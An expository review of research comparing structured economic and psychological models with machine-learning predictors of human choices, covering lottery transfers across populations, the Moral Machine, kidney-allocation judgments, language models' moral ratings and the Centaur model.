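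A single transfer, say from Swiss students to Chinese ones, reveals little about how well a model usually transfers. In the dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics*, Wu (2026), one of the study's five authors, points out that a tiny error on one target can be luck, and that researchers who choose the pair of pools themselves may choose one that makes the model look good. The study therefore treats both pools as random draws and estimates the range of errors to expect.

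To find that range, the researchers trained each model on every pool in turn and tested it on each of the other 43, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfer errors per model. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors is the *forecast interval* for a transfer to a pool nobody has seen yet. If there are n pools, the model trains on r of them, and the interval runs from the (1 − τ) to the τ quantile, then

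probability that the interval contains the new error ≥ (2τ − 1) × (n − r) / (n + 1)

With n = 44, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, this is 0.90 × 43/45, or 86%.

The fraction 43/45 is needed because the new pool is not in the data. Adding a 45th pool would make 45 × 44 = 1,980 transfers possible. If the pools are interchangeable, the transfer to the new pool behaves like a random draw from all 1,980. The 1,892 observed transfers make up 43/45 of these, and at least 90% of them lie inside the interval. The interval therefore contains at least 43/45 × 90% = 86% of all possible transfers, even if every transfer involving the new pool falls outside.

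The guarantee requires the pools to be *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody has reason in advance to expect the new pool to differ from the old ones in a particular direction. A steady change in behaviour over time would violate this, as would a biased choice of locations, which the economist Hunt Allcott found in a series of energy-saving experiments in the United States. The guarantee doesn't require any of the models to be correct, or people in different pools to resemble each other.

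The 44 pools fit the assumption poorly, because 30 of them come from one study with nearly identical lotteries. Andrews and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, treating each of the 14 papers as a single unit. The guarantee fell to 78%, and the flexible learners still transferred worse.

### Errors within and between groups

When predicting within a pool, the random forest and kernel regression each had lower errors than both structured models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. The average was 1.12 times for a version of prospect theory that fits only γ and treats utility as linear in money.

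The table shows the 86% forecast intervals for transfers between pools.

| Model | Transfer error, dollars | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

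The lower ends are almost the same, so in a favourable case it hardly matters which model one uses. In an unfavourable case it matters a great deal. The flexible learners' upper bounds are about twice as high in dollars, and the forest's error can be more than six times the best achievable one. (These are ratios of square roots, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to a fourfold difference in MSE.)

Expected utility was the least accurate of the four within pools, yet it has the lowest upper bound on shortfall. With only one parameter, it can't fit much that is peculiar to one pool. It also doesn't fit the target pool especially well even when trained on it, which partly explains its low deterioration and makes that result less impressive.

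The difference between the models could be more than statistical noise even though their forecast intervals overlap. These intervals describe how much errors vary from one transfer to the next, and this variation would remain even with data from thousands of pools. Comparing the two models on the same transfers is more informative. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. In most pairs the two errors were similar, but in the worst case the forest's error was 32.8 times as large as prospect theory's.

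All of the models made large errors in the most extreme transfers, which lie outside the intervals. The largest error was about $42,500 for the forest and $28,000 for prospect theory. Prospect theory never predicts a certainty equivalent outside the range of a lottery's prizes, so at least one pool must have involved very large sums.

Andrews and colleagues also examined what happens if the new pool comes from a different source than the old ones. In effect, this gives some of the 44 pools more weight as targets than others. Under any weighting, prospect theory's upper bound on transfer shortfall is at or below the forest's if the bound is set at the 86.6th percentile or higher. For the error in dollars, this holds only from the 95.4th percentile, so it does not quite hold at the 95th percentile used in the table. Reweighting also provides little evidence about a new pool unlike any of the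 44.

The flexible learners did better when trained on three pools instead of one. The forest's interval shrank considerably and the gap with the structured models narrowed, but those models remained ahead.

### New people or new lotteries

One possible explanation is overfitting. A flexible learner may pick up habits peculiar to the people in one pool, which would improve its predictions for them but worsen its predictions for everyone else. The 30-country study can test this because 29 of its pools answered the same 28 lotteries and the other answered 24 of them. Transfers among these pools therefore involve a response shift with almost no input shift.

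On these transfers, the four models had nearly identical intervals for the error in dollars. All the shortfall ratios were small, with upper bounds of about 1.25 or less. If the forest had been overfitting to particular people, it should have done worse here too.

A forest can do well on this test without learning any general pattern in how people respond to lotteries. It only has to store the average answer to each of the 28 lotteries in one country and predict the same answers in the next. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how much the countries differ, as it does for a structured model that carries over its parameters.

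The researchers then varied the lotteries instead of the people. They treated each of the 24 lotteries that all 30 pools had answered as a separate dataset, containing answers from every country. They trained the models on one lottery and tested them on another, so the people stayed the same and only the input changed. The structured models now did much better, by a wider margin than in the original comparison.

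Training on a single lottery is an extreme test because the forest can then make only one prediction. But the structured models also kept their advantage with three or five training lotteries. After training on one lottery, the version of prospect theory with only γ had the lowest upper bound of the structured models, and the full four-parameter version had the highest. With so little variety in the data, extra parameters hurt the structured models too.

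The pairs in the main analysis support the same conclusion. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict how many times larger the forest's error would be than prospect theory's, using only the number of answers in each pool and facts about the lotteries, such as the average and spread of the prizes. Always guessing the same ratio gave an MSE of 2.57. Using facts about the training pool reduced this to 0.98, and using facts about both pools reduced it to 0.76. Facts about the target pool alone hardly helped. The researchers could therefore predict much of the forest's disadvantage without knowing how anyone in either pool had answered.

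The most useful fact about a training pool was whether the larger prize varied. In three pools, only the probabilities changed. After training on one of these three, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times after training on the other pools. A forest trained on such a pool cannot learn that prizes matter, because its trees have no differences in prizes to split on.

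The three pools supply the training data for 129 of the 1,892 transfers, and only about 95 transfers, the top 5%, lie above the upper bound. The forest's high upper bounds in the main table may therefore be due largely to three experiments that few people would choose as training data for predicting choices about other prizes.

The 30-country study has the opposite effect. It accounts for almost half of the transfers (870 of 1,892), and these involve nearly the same lotteries in both pools. If the forest and prospect theory did equally well on them, the 1.43 implies an average ratio of roughly 1.8 for the remaining 893. The structured model's advantage on new lotteries would then be substantial even without the three unusual pools.

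To predict new lotteries, a flexible learner needs to train on varied lotteries rather than on more answers to the same few. Training on many pools can provide that variety if the pools differ.

Since prospect theory is itself flexible on two-prize lotteries, it differs from a forest mainly in what it does where it has no data.

### From prizes of 50 to a prize of 200

Suppose people say how much a 50% chance of winning a prize is worth to them. The training data contain prizes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the average answer is always 42% of the prize, from 4.2 for the smallest to 21 for the largest. Expected utility with u(x) = x^0.8 fits these averages perfectly, since 0.5^(1/0.8) = 0.42. So does a decision tree that gives each prize its own leaf.

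Now the prize is 200. Expected utility continues its curve and predicts 84. The tree's last split is between 40 and 50, so it puts the new lottery in the leaf for 50 and predicts 21. A forest would predict slightly less, because some of its trees would have trained on random samples that left out the prize of 50. Kernel regression does even worse. In the form that Andrews and colleagues used, the influence of each training lottery shrinks toward zero with distance, so the prediction for a prize this far away is about 0.

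| Model | Prediction | Miss if the true answer is 84 | Miss if the true answer is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 84 | 0 | 34 |
| Decision tree | 21 | 63 | 29 |
| Kernel regression | 0 | 84 | 50 |

The last column shows the case where people become more cautious when the stakes are high and value the chance of winning 200 at only 50. Expected utility then predicts too high a value, and the tree's prediction is closer even though it ignored the size of the prize. With these numbers, the structured model is more accurate only if the true value is above about 53.

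That possibility is realistic. Fehr-Duda and colleagues, whose data from China form one of the 44 pools, reported in 2010 that relative risk aversion increases with the stakes, meaning that people give up a larger share of a lottery's average payout to avoid the risk. A power function such as x^0.8 cannot express this, because it implies that people value a given gamble at the same share of the prize whether the prize is 10 or 10,000. In the study's data, the fitted curves were evidently close enough to be useful for most new lotteries.

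Part of the tree's problem is that it predicts the certainty equivalent itself rather than its share of the prize. If it predicted the share, it would learn 42% and give 84 for the new lottery, as expected utility does. For other lotteries, researchers could divide by the expected value instead of the prize. This would build in one assumption from theory, that valuations grow in proportion to the stakes. Andrews and colleagues didn't test such a version, so it is unclear how much of the structured models' advantage comes from their psychology and how much from this assumption. In the 2015 competition, a few simple comparisons between the options improved flexible learners' predictions more than the psychological inputs did.

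### How widely the result applies

The study covers one task, valuing lotteries with two prizes, and only two flexible learners, neither of them a neural network. The main analysis also used the software's default settings for the forest and kernel regression, because choosing the settings that predicted best within the training pool suited the models to the old lotteries and made transfer worse.

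They left hybrids to future work, although a hybrid could in principle combine the two strengths by following the theory where it has no data and correcting the theory where it does. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* tested a hybrid of this kind on the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. It pretrained a neural network on an economic model, much as Bourgin and colleagues did with BEAST. The hybrid predicted these prices substantially better than either the economic model or purely data-driven methods, but they are market prices rather than individual judgments.

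In the same-lottery test, the structured and flexible models lost about the same small amount of accuracy when moved between countries. This result covers only 28 lotteries and does not show that response shifts are harmless. Both kinds of model predicted less accurately when moved from choices13k to the laboratory, where people's responses differed more. Andrews and colleagues also carried each model over without refitting it, so their experiments did not measure how much a few answers from the new group would help either kind.

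Wu describes the evidence as suggestive, and Liang, a coauthor, writes that more empirical work is needed to establish how broadly the result applies. Liang notes that lotteries with more than two prizes would test prospect theory better because the theory rules out more patterns there, so good predictions would be stronger evidence that the theory has the right structure.

Some support comes from other fields. In 2019 Gechter and colleagues compared methods for deciding how to run conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families if they meet requirements such as sending their children to school. In a new setting, structural economic models led to better policy recommendations than black-box methods.

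Research on games gives more mixed results. A simple structured model called Level-1 assumes that each player expects the opponent to pick every action equally often, and so chooses the action with the highest average payoff. It predicted people's first moves in existing laboratory games very well. In 2019, Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to recognise games where Level-1 would do badly, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. Level-1 predicted their choices poorly because its central assumption was wrong in these games. The choices still followed consistent patterns, which another model explained better.

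Fudenberg and Liang also looked at games in which a machine learning algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and Level-1 did not, and found that people were avoiding risky actions. With risk aversion added, Level-1 predicted the existing data as well as the algorithm. It also did well on new games, including in a 2022 study by Külpmann and Kuzmics, who fitted models to games with two actions per player and tested them on games with three.

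## The Moral Machine: predicting choices about whom a car should spare

Fudenberg and Liang improved a structured model of games by studying the cases that a machine learning algorithm predicted better. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, did the same for moral choices, using over 12 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. A neural network predicted these decisions slightly better than their structured model, but only when trained on more than about 100,000 of them. The two models' errors differed most on a few kinds of dilemma, which pointed to rules that the structured model lacked. With those rules added, the structured model predicted almost as well as the network. Both models need every dilemma described as a fixed list of characters, and most moral questions don't come in that form.

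### The dilemmas and the choice model

In the Moral Machine, an online game, players decided whether a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone should stay in its lane or swerve. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who published the results in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. The game had 20 kinds of character, including girls, pregnant women, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The dilemmas also varied in which group the car was heading for and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Agrawal and colleagues used only the 12,478,340 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

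Their choice model gives each side of the road a value:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here uᵢ is the weight of character i, and lᵢ is 1 if that character is on the side and 0 otherwise. Similarly, λₘ is the weight of a moral principle, and fₘ is 1 if the principle applies. The Luce rule turns the two values into the probability of sparing each side. The model has two principles. One penalises a side that the car can spare only by swerving, because many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. The other penalises pedestrians crossing illegally.

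Suppose a woman has a weight of 1.0 and a cat 0.2, and that the penalties are 0.4 for swerving and 0.9 for crossing illegally. (These numbers are invented.)

| Dilemma | Woman's side | Cat's side | Chance of sparing the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car heading for the cat, which is crossing illegally | 1.0 | 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −1.1 | 89% |
| Car heading for the woman, who is crossing illegally | 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.3 | 0.2 | 38% |

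The first prediction is plausible. The second implies that most people would kill a woman to save a cat because she crossed at the wrong time, and the fitted model made errors of this kind.

Agrawal and colleagues fitted several versions of the model to 80% of the decisions and tested them on the other 20%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for every character | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% |
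| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| Separate weights and the two principles | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

Letting the characters' weights differ brought most of the improvement, and the two principles added another three percentage points. The network, which had three layers of 32 units, added only one more point. It received the same information as the best choice model, but it had to learn from the data that a girl counts the same on the left of the road as on the right, along with everything else built into the formula.

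That helps explain why the network needed so many decisions. With the amount of data in a large laboratory experiment, the choice models already predicted about as well as they ever would, while the network did poorly. The network overtook them only above roughly 100,000 decisions. For comparison, choices13k records over a million choices.

### Rules the first model lacked

Agrawal and colleagues next looked for dilemmas on which the network was right and the choice model was wrong. The table shows four of them, with the share of people who spared the character in the car's path.

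| In the car's path | In the other lane | Observed | Choice model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman crossing illegally | Cat crossing legally | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Old woman crossing illegally | Cat crossing legally | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |
| Man | Boy | 11.3% | 41.7% | 9.7% |
| Old woman crossing legally | Girl crossing illegally | 26.8% | 57.0% | 26.9% |

In the first two dilemmas, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally add up to more than the difference between the weights assigned to a woman and a cat. Players evidently saw a choice between a human and an animal, and this mattered more to them than the lane or the signal. In the last two, they saw a choice between old and young. A model that only adds separate weights has no term for the kind of choice players face.

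To fix this, Agrawal and colleagues added six such terms to the model as new rules, one for each contrast: human or animal, old or young, more or fewer lives, fat or fit, male or female, and high or low status. In the invented example, a bonus of 1.8 for the human side would raise the chance of sparing the woman who crosses illegally from 38% to 79%. The six rules raised the real model's accuracy to 77.1%, closing about three quarters of its gap with the network.

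Awad and colleagues had already built the dilemmas around the six contrasts, although they did not tell the players. This makes the contrasts a good test of the method, because examining the errors recovered a structure that was already in the dilemmas. The network seems to have learned this structure too, since adding the six contrasts to its inputs improved its predictions when data were scarce but made no difference when data were plentiful.

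But the same fact limits what we can learn from the improved model about other dilemmas. Groups of pedestrians on a real street would seldom divide neatly into old and young or fat and fit. In a mixed group, most of the six rules would not apply, and the model would fall back on its original weights and two principles. Agrawal and colleagues did not test it on dilemmas generated in a different way, so the 77.1% applies only to the game's own mix of dilemmas.

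### Why a network can be a better guide than the data

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) recommend improving a model by comparing it with a well-trained network rather than with the data directly. They argue that in a very large dataset, the model's largest misses mostly reflect noise. The method is named for the idea that a theorist should regret only avoidable errors.

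For any dilemma, let f be the true choice rate, g the structured model's prediction and y the observed rate, which equals f plus noise with variance σ². The average squared gap between the data and the model is then

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the model's real error and the second is noise. If f̂ is the network's prediction, the gap between the network and the model is

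E(f̂ − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E(f − g)(f̂ − f) + E(f̂ − f)²

The last two terms come from the network's errors. When their sum is less than σ², the network is a better guide to the model's mistakes than the data are. More training data reduce the network's errors, but not the noise in a dilemma that only a few people answered.

Suppose 70% of people would spare one side and the model predicts 60%. If 25 people have answered, the observed rate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, almost as much as the model's real error of 10 points. A network that is typically off by 3 points shows the model's error much more clearly. Picking out the largest gaps between the observed rates and the model's predictions makes the problem worse, because among millions of dilemmas, these tend to be the ones with the most extreme noise.

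Agrawal and colleagues could not know the true rates, so they assumed the network was good enough once it predicted better than the choice model. In their most striking example, the car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. In the data, 99.4% of 649 answers were to kill the humans. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of answers were to kill the humans, so it is almost certain that the 99.4% figure is a data error and the models' predictions are about right.

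Chance cannot explain a gap that large. If the true rate were 17%, the rate observed in 649 independent answers would usually be within 3 points of that. Something else must be responsible, perhaps one person or program answering hundreds of times. The derivation assumes ordinary random noise, so it does not cover faults like this. The advice still works because the network draws on many similar dilemmas, and one corrupted record has little influence on it.

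The researchers went through four rounds of comparing, adding rules and refitting. For this paper they used 15,226,477 decisions and held out whole dilemmas for testing, so the accuracies differ from those in the earlier paper.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Character weights and two principles | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
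| With contrasts that depend on lane and signal | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Lookup table of each dilemma's answers | 80.4% |

The lookup table overestimates the noise ceiling because its averages include the answers it is predicting. For example, a dilemma with only one answer counts as perfectly predictable. Even with this inflated ceiling, the final choice model and the network both achieve 88% of the possible improvement over guessing.

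An automatic search for features did worse than the model with six rules that a person had chosen. The researchers gave a model every pair and triple of the original inputs and let a statistical procedure discard the useless ones. The procedure kept 181 of 1,562 features, and the model reached 75.8%. Whether a dilemma sets only humans against only animals depends on all the characters at once, so no pair or triple of inputs captures it.

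The final choice model has about 210 weights, up from 22 at the start, and they are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, a dog has a higher weight (0.333) than an old man (0.271) because a separate rule adds 1.034 to the human side when humans face animals. Understanding how the model treats dogs therefore requires adding up several such terms. The model is still much smaller than the neural network, which has over 3,000 parameters, and a person can state what each of its terms means.

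A much bigger network has not done noticeably better. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a different subset of the game's data, from players who had filled in a survey. With 104,000 parameters, it predicted 77.1% of decisions on held-out dilemmas, and larger versions reached at most 77.5%. Its predictions also changed when the two groups swapped places, so Goel and colleagues had to average its predictions over both orders, a step the choice model doesn't need because its formula gives the same answer in either order.

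### Three effects and a fresh test

Some of the later rules described behaviour the researchers had not expected. Searching millions of records for patterns will turn up some accidental ones, so Agrawal and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 new participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test three of the patterns.

The first pattern was that players strongly favoured humans over animals, but much less so when the human was a criminal. When the choice was between a man and a dog, participants in the new experiment spared a criminal less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. The differences ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

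The second was about children who cross illegally. In the game, when the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally and an old man was in the other lane, 64% of players spared the boy. With an adult added to each side, only 52% spared the boy's side. When the boy was crossing legally, the extra adults made no difference. Players may have excused a child for breaking the rules unless he was with an adult who should have known better. Agrawal and colleagues predicted four such differences in the new experiment, and three were significant. This is the weakest of the three results, and the paper reports it inconsistently. In the text, the effect is in the predicted direction, but in a supplementary table, participants spared the children more often with the adult than without. Either the table's labels are in the wrong order or the effect was the opposite of the prediction.

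The third pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading for a woman, participants treated her as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian. They treated a man in the same position almost as if he were crossing illegally. They spared him 14% of the time, while the halfway point was 25%. The same happened with large people and athletes. All eight predictions about this pattern held, four of a difference and four of no difference.

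Participants in the new experiment also spared the humans more often than players of the game had, a shift the researchers did not set out to measure. Players spared a criminal rather than a dog in 37% to 56% of decisions, depending on the lane and the signal, while participants did so in 63% to 78%. The pattern therefore carried over to a new group, but choice rates fitted to the game would have been far off. The difference may be partly because the experiment excluded people who failed attention checks, while anyone could play the game for fun.

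### Who should get the kidney

Each Moral Machine player answered about 13 dilemmas, too few to fit a separate model to each person. Participants in kidney allocation studies each answer many more questions. In each one, they see descriptions of two patients and decide which should receive the only available kidney.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted models to each of 55 people from two earlier studies. The patients differed in four or five features, such as the number of dependents, the years of life a transplant would add and how much they drank. Their structured model has two stages. It first converts each feature into points, using a curve that it learns for that person, and then applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the two totals:

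P(first patient) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ hⱼ(x₁ⱼ) − Σ hⱼ(x₂ⱼ))))

Here x₁ⱼ is the first patient's value on feature j, and hⱼ is the curve for that feature. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is logistic regression, the method Agrawal and colleagues used to fit their choice model. Curves that bend can also capture preferences like those of one participant, who cared a great deal about whether a patient had any dependents and much less about whether the patient had one or two. In this model, one feature can also change the curves for the others, but each curve must only rise or only fall.

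| Model of one person's choices | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The flexible learners had no advantage when trained on only one person's answers, as their higher variance would lead one to expect. The two-stage model's lead over logistic regression is too small to mean much, because accuracy varied by about 5 percentage points around these averages.

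This is a little surprising, because people do seem to use curves and thresholds. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Ten described thresholds or other uneven ways of using a feature. Some ignored features to make the decision easier, and some counted the points in each patient's favour. A weighted sum will often pick the same patient as these rules, much as Dawes's crude formulas often matched better ones. When Cousins and colleagues simulated five people who used rules like these, the two-stage model predicted 89% of choices and logistic regression 85%. Modelling the rules more faithfully therefore improves prediction only a little, but it may matter more to a patient or doctor who wants to know why a system chose as it did.

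Language models have not yet shown an advantage on such choices either. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained four language models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more decisions per person. The models predicted 54% to 58% of choices before this training, little better than a coin flip, and 69% to 77% afterwards. A decision tree trained only on the same 3,960 decisions, with a few splits on age, drinking and dependents, reached 78%. Anything the language models had learned about medicine and morality from other text did not help them beat the tree.

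These accuracies are lower than those of Cousins and colleagues, probably in part because each model here had to fit all 132 people. The two studies also used different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fitting a separate model to each person seems to work better for kidney allocation than it did in the 2018 lottery competition, perhaps because people disagree more firmly about how much drinking or dependents should matter than about small gambles.

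Untrained language models also answered too uniformly. On 14 kidney cases, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for each of eight language models. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better on every feature, but they often differed from the human majority when features conflicted, which is where a prediction would be most useful.

Larger language models come closer to average human preferences, but slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 versions of these models dilemmas like those in the game and measured how strongly each of nine factors, such as age or species, affected their choices. The distance from the human averages shrank by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. This measure ignores how the factors combine. A model could match all nine averages without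 reproducing people's tendency to protect criminals less than they protect other humans, so matching the averages is a weaker test than predicting the answer to each dilemma.

### How often people change their answers

As with lotteries, inconsistent answers limit how well any model can predict moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers to kidney cases. Participants compared 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

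On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly divided. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore have been wrong that often. If the people Cousins and colleagues studied were about as consistent, 90% accuracy leaves little room for any model to improve.

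Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's answers are not just random noise, because they were more common on pairs that a person found difficult. But under the Bradley-Terry rule, random noise alone would produce this pattern, even if the person's values and the amount of noise stayed constant. A person with a 90% chance of choosing one patient will give two different answers to the same pair 18% of the time. If the patients are more closely matched and the chance is 60%, the answers will differ 48% of the time.

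Comparing the models over time gives better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the least stable participants, a network trained on one session usually became less accurate as the person answered more questions. This response shift occurs within one person over days, rather than between populations. Some of the other participants came to rely more on the features they cared about most, which could reflect either clearer views or fatigue. Their choices alone cannot show which, but the difference matters for a system meant to follow a person's considered judgment. In the interviews, four of the 20 people changed an opinion while explaining it.

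People whose judgments were less stable were also harder to predict. Networks fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together did worse than the individual networks for every group, which again suggests that people's moral weights differ.

### Moral cases written in prose

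All these models require someone to decide in advance which features matter. The Moral Machine's choice model has no weight for a cyclist, and a kidney model can't use a fact that is not among its features. Any detail of a case written in prose could affect how people judge it, so the structured models described here can't predict those judgments until a person or a language model has translated the case into features.

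Researchers have collected large sets of such cases. ETHICS, from 2021, covers justice, duty, virtue and common sense, and Social Chemistry 101, from 2020, pairs about 100,000 situations with rules of thumb. As Takemoto points out, collections like these use people's answers to give each case a correct label. They are therefore less suited than the Moral Machine to testing whether a model can predict how people's opinions divide.

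Language models predict average judgments very well on familiar cases. Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between human ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of GPT-3.5. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models were relying on wording from their training data. They changed a few words in each of 30 of the scenarios to alter the meaning greatly. About half of 374 participants rated the original versions and the rest rated the new ones, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

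| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.8 | −4.0 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.2 | −1.6 |

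The ratings of four language models correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher for the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. People's ratings changed by 2.2 points on average after the rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by only 0.4.

This is an input shift in which the new cases look almost the same as the old ones, and the fall could not be predicted from the high score on the originals. Part of the fall may come from the narrower range of people's average ratings for the reworded scenarios, which lowers a correlation even if the typical error stays the same. The researchers also wrote the new versions to separate wording from meaning, so ordinary new cases should cause less trouble. The four models are also old by now, and newer ones may well distinguish "shaming" from "shaving".

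Training on human choices did not solve the problem. One of the four models, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. On the reworded scenarios, its correlation with people's judgments was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the original Llama.

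## Centaur and other models trained on long sequences of choices

Centaur did poorly on reworded moral scenarios, but it does much better on psychology experiments where people make dozens or hundreds of choices in a row. After training on such choices, it predicts a new participant's next choice better than nearly all the structured models its developers compared it with. A good part of this lead comes from the participant's own earlier choices, which Centaur receives and many of the structured models do not. When Centaur receives each lottery problem on its own, it predicts only about as well as prospect theory.

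### From a language model to Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a dataset they compiled. Psych-101 covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. It includes choices13k and data from the 2018 competition, along with memory tests, categorisation tasks and *bandit* tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options and learn from experience how much reward each one gives.

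The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as text, starting with the instructions and then giving every problem, response and result in order. For example, the text might record that the participant pressed G and got 90 points. The sessions are long, and Oh and Gobet (2026) report a median of 4,183 tokens in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

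Retraining all 70 billion parameters would have been expensive, so Binz and colleagues left them unchanged and added small matrices beside the large ones. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, the same layer of Centaur computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 131,072. Across the whole model, the added weights amount to 0.15% of the original parameters. Training adjusted only these added weights and counted only errors in predicting human responses, so the model was not trained to predict the text of the instructions. Training took about five days on one chip.

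Centaur is therefore a flexible learner, but it starts with what Llama learned from ordinary text, much as Bourgin and colleagues' network started with what it had learned from BEAST.

### New participants and new experiments

The lottery studies mostly scored predictions of a group's choice rate. Binz and colleagues scored predictions of each person's individual responses, using the *negative log-likelihood*, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better. In a choice between two options, a model that always gives each option a probability of 50% scores 0.69. Giving the actual response a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and giving it 10% scores 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

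The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each Psych-101 experiment and tested it on data from the rest. They then tested it on experiments outside Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
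| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means, roughly, that Centaur gave the actual response a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Llama scored within 0.02 of the cognitive models without any training on Psych-101, using only the text of each session.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but some of the 160 experiments have no cognitive model to compare with. Oh and Gobet list 46 sets of test data, 38 of which have one. In their table of the published scores, the cognitive model is ahead twice. It leads on the *horizon task*, a bandit task in which people make either one or six free choices (0.36 against 0.40). It also leads on a grammar test (1.41 against 1.44), where it is just a lookup table of how often people gave each answer.

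The second row of the main table comes from the *two-step task*, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places, where a second choice may bring a reward. The new experiment replaces the spaceships in the Psych-101 version of the story with magic carpets. The third row comes from a game called Maggie's farm, which adds a third option to the horizon task. The cognitive model did badly on this game, scoring close to the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options.

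Differences in training may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Andrews and colleagues found with lotteries, where structured models transferred better. In the Maggie's farm test, the cognitive model took its parameter values from the horizon task alone, while Centaur had trained on many bandit tasks, including some with more than three options. If the new game also awarded points in a different range, a parameter that converts points into choice probabilities would be wrong from the start.

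Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six more kinds of task, including the Moral Machine and economic games. It generally predicted people's responses better than Llama did, but the researchers did not compare it with structured models on these tasks. The evidence that Centaur transfers better than a structured model therefore comes from two experiments, both very similar to tasks in its training data.

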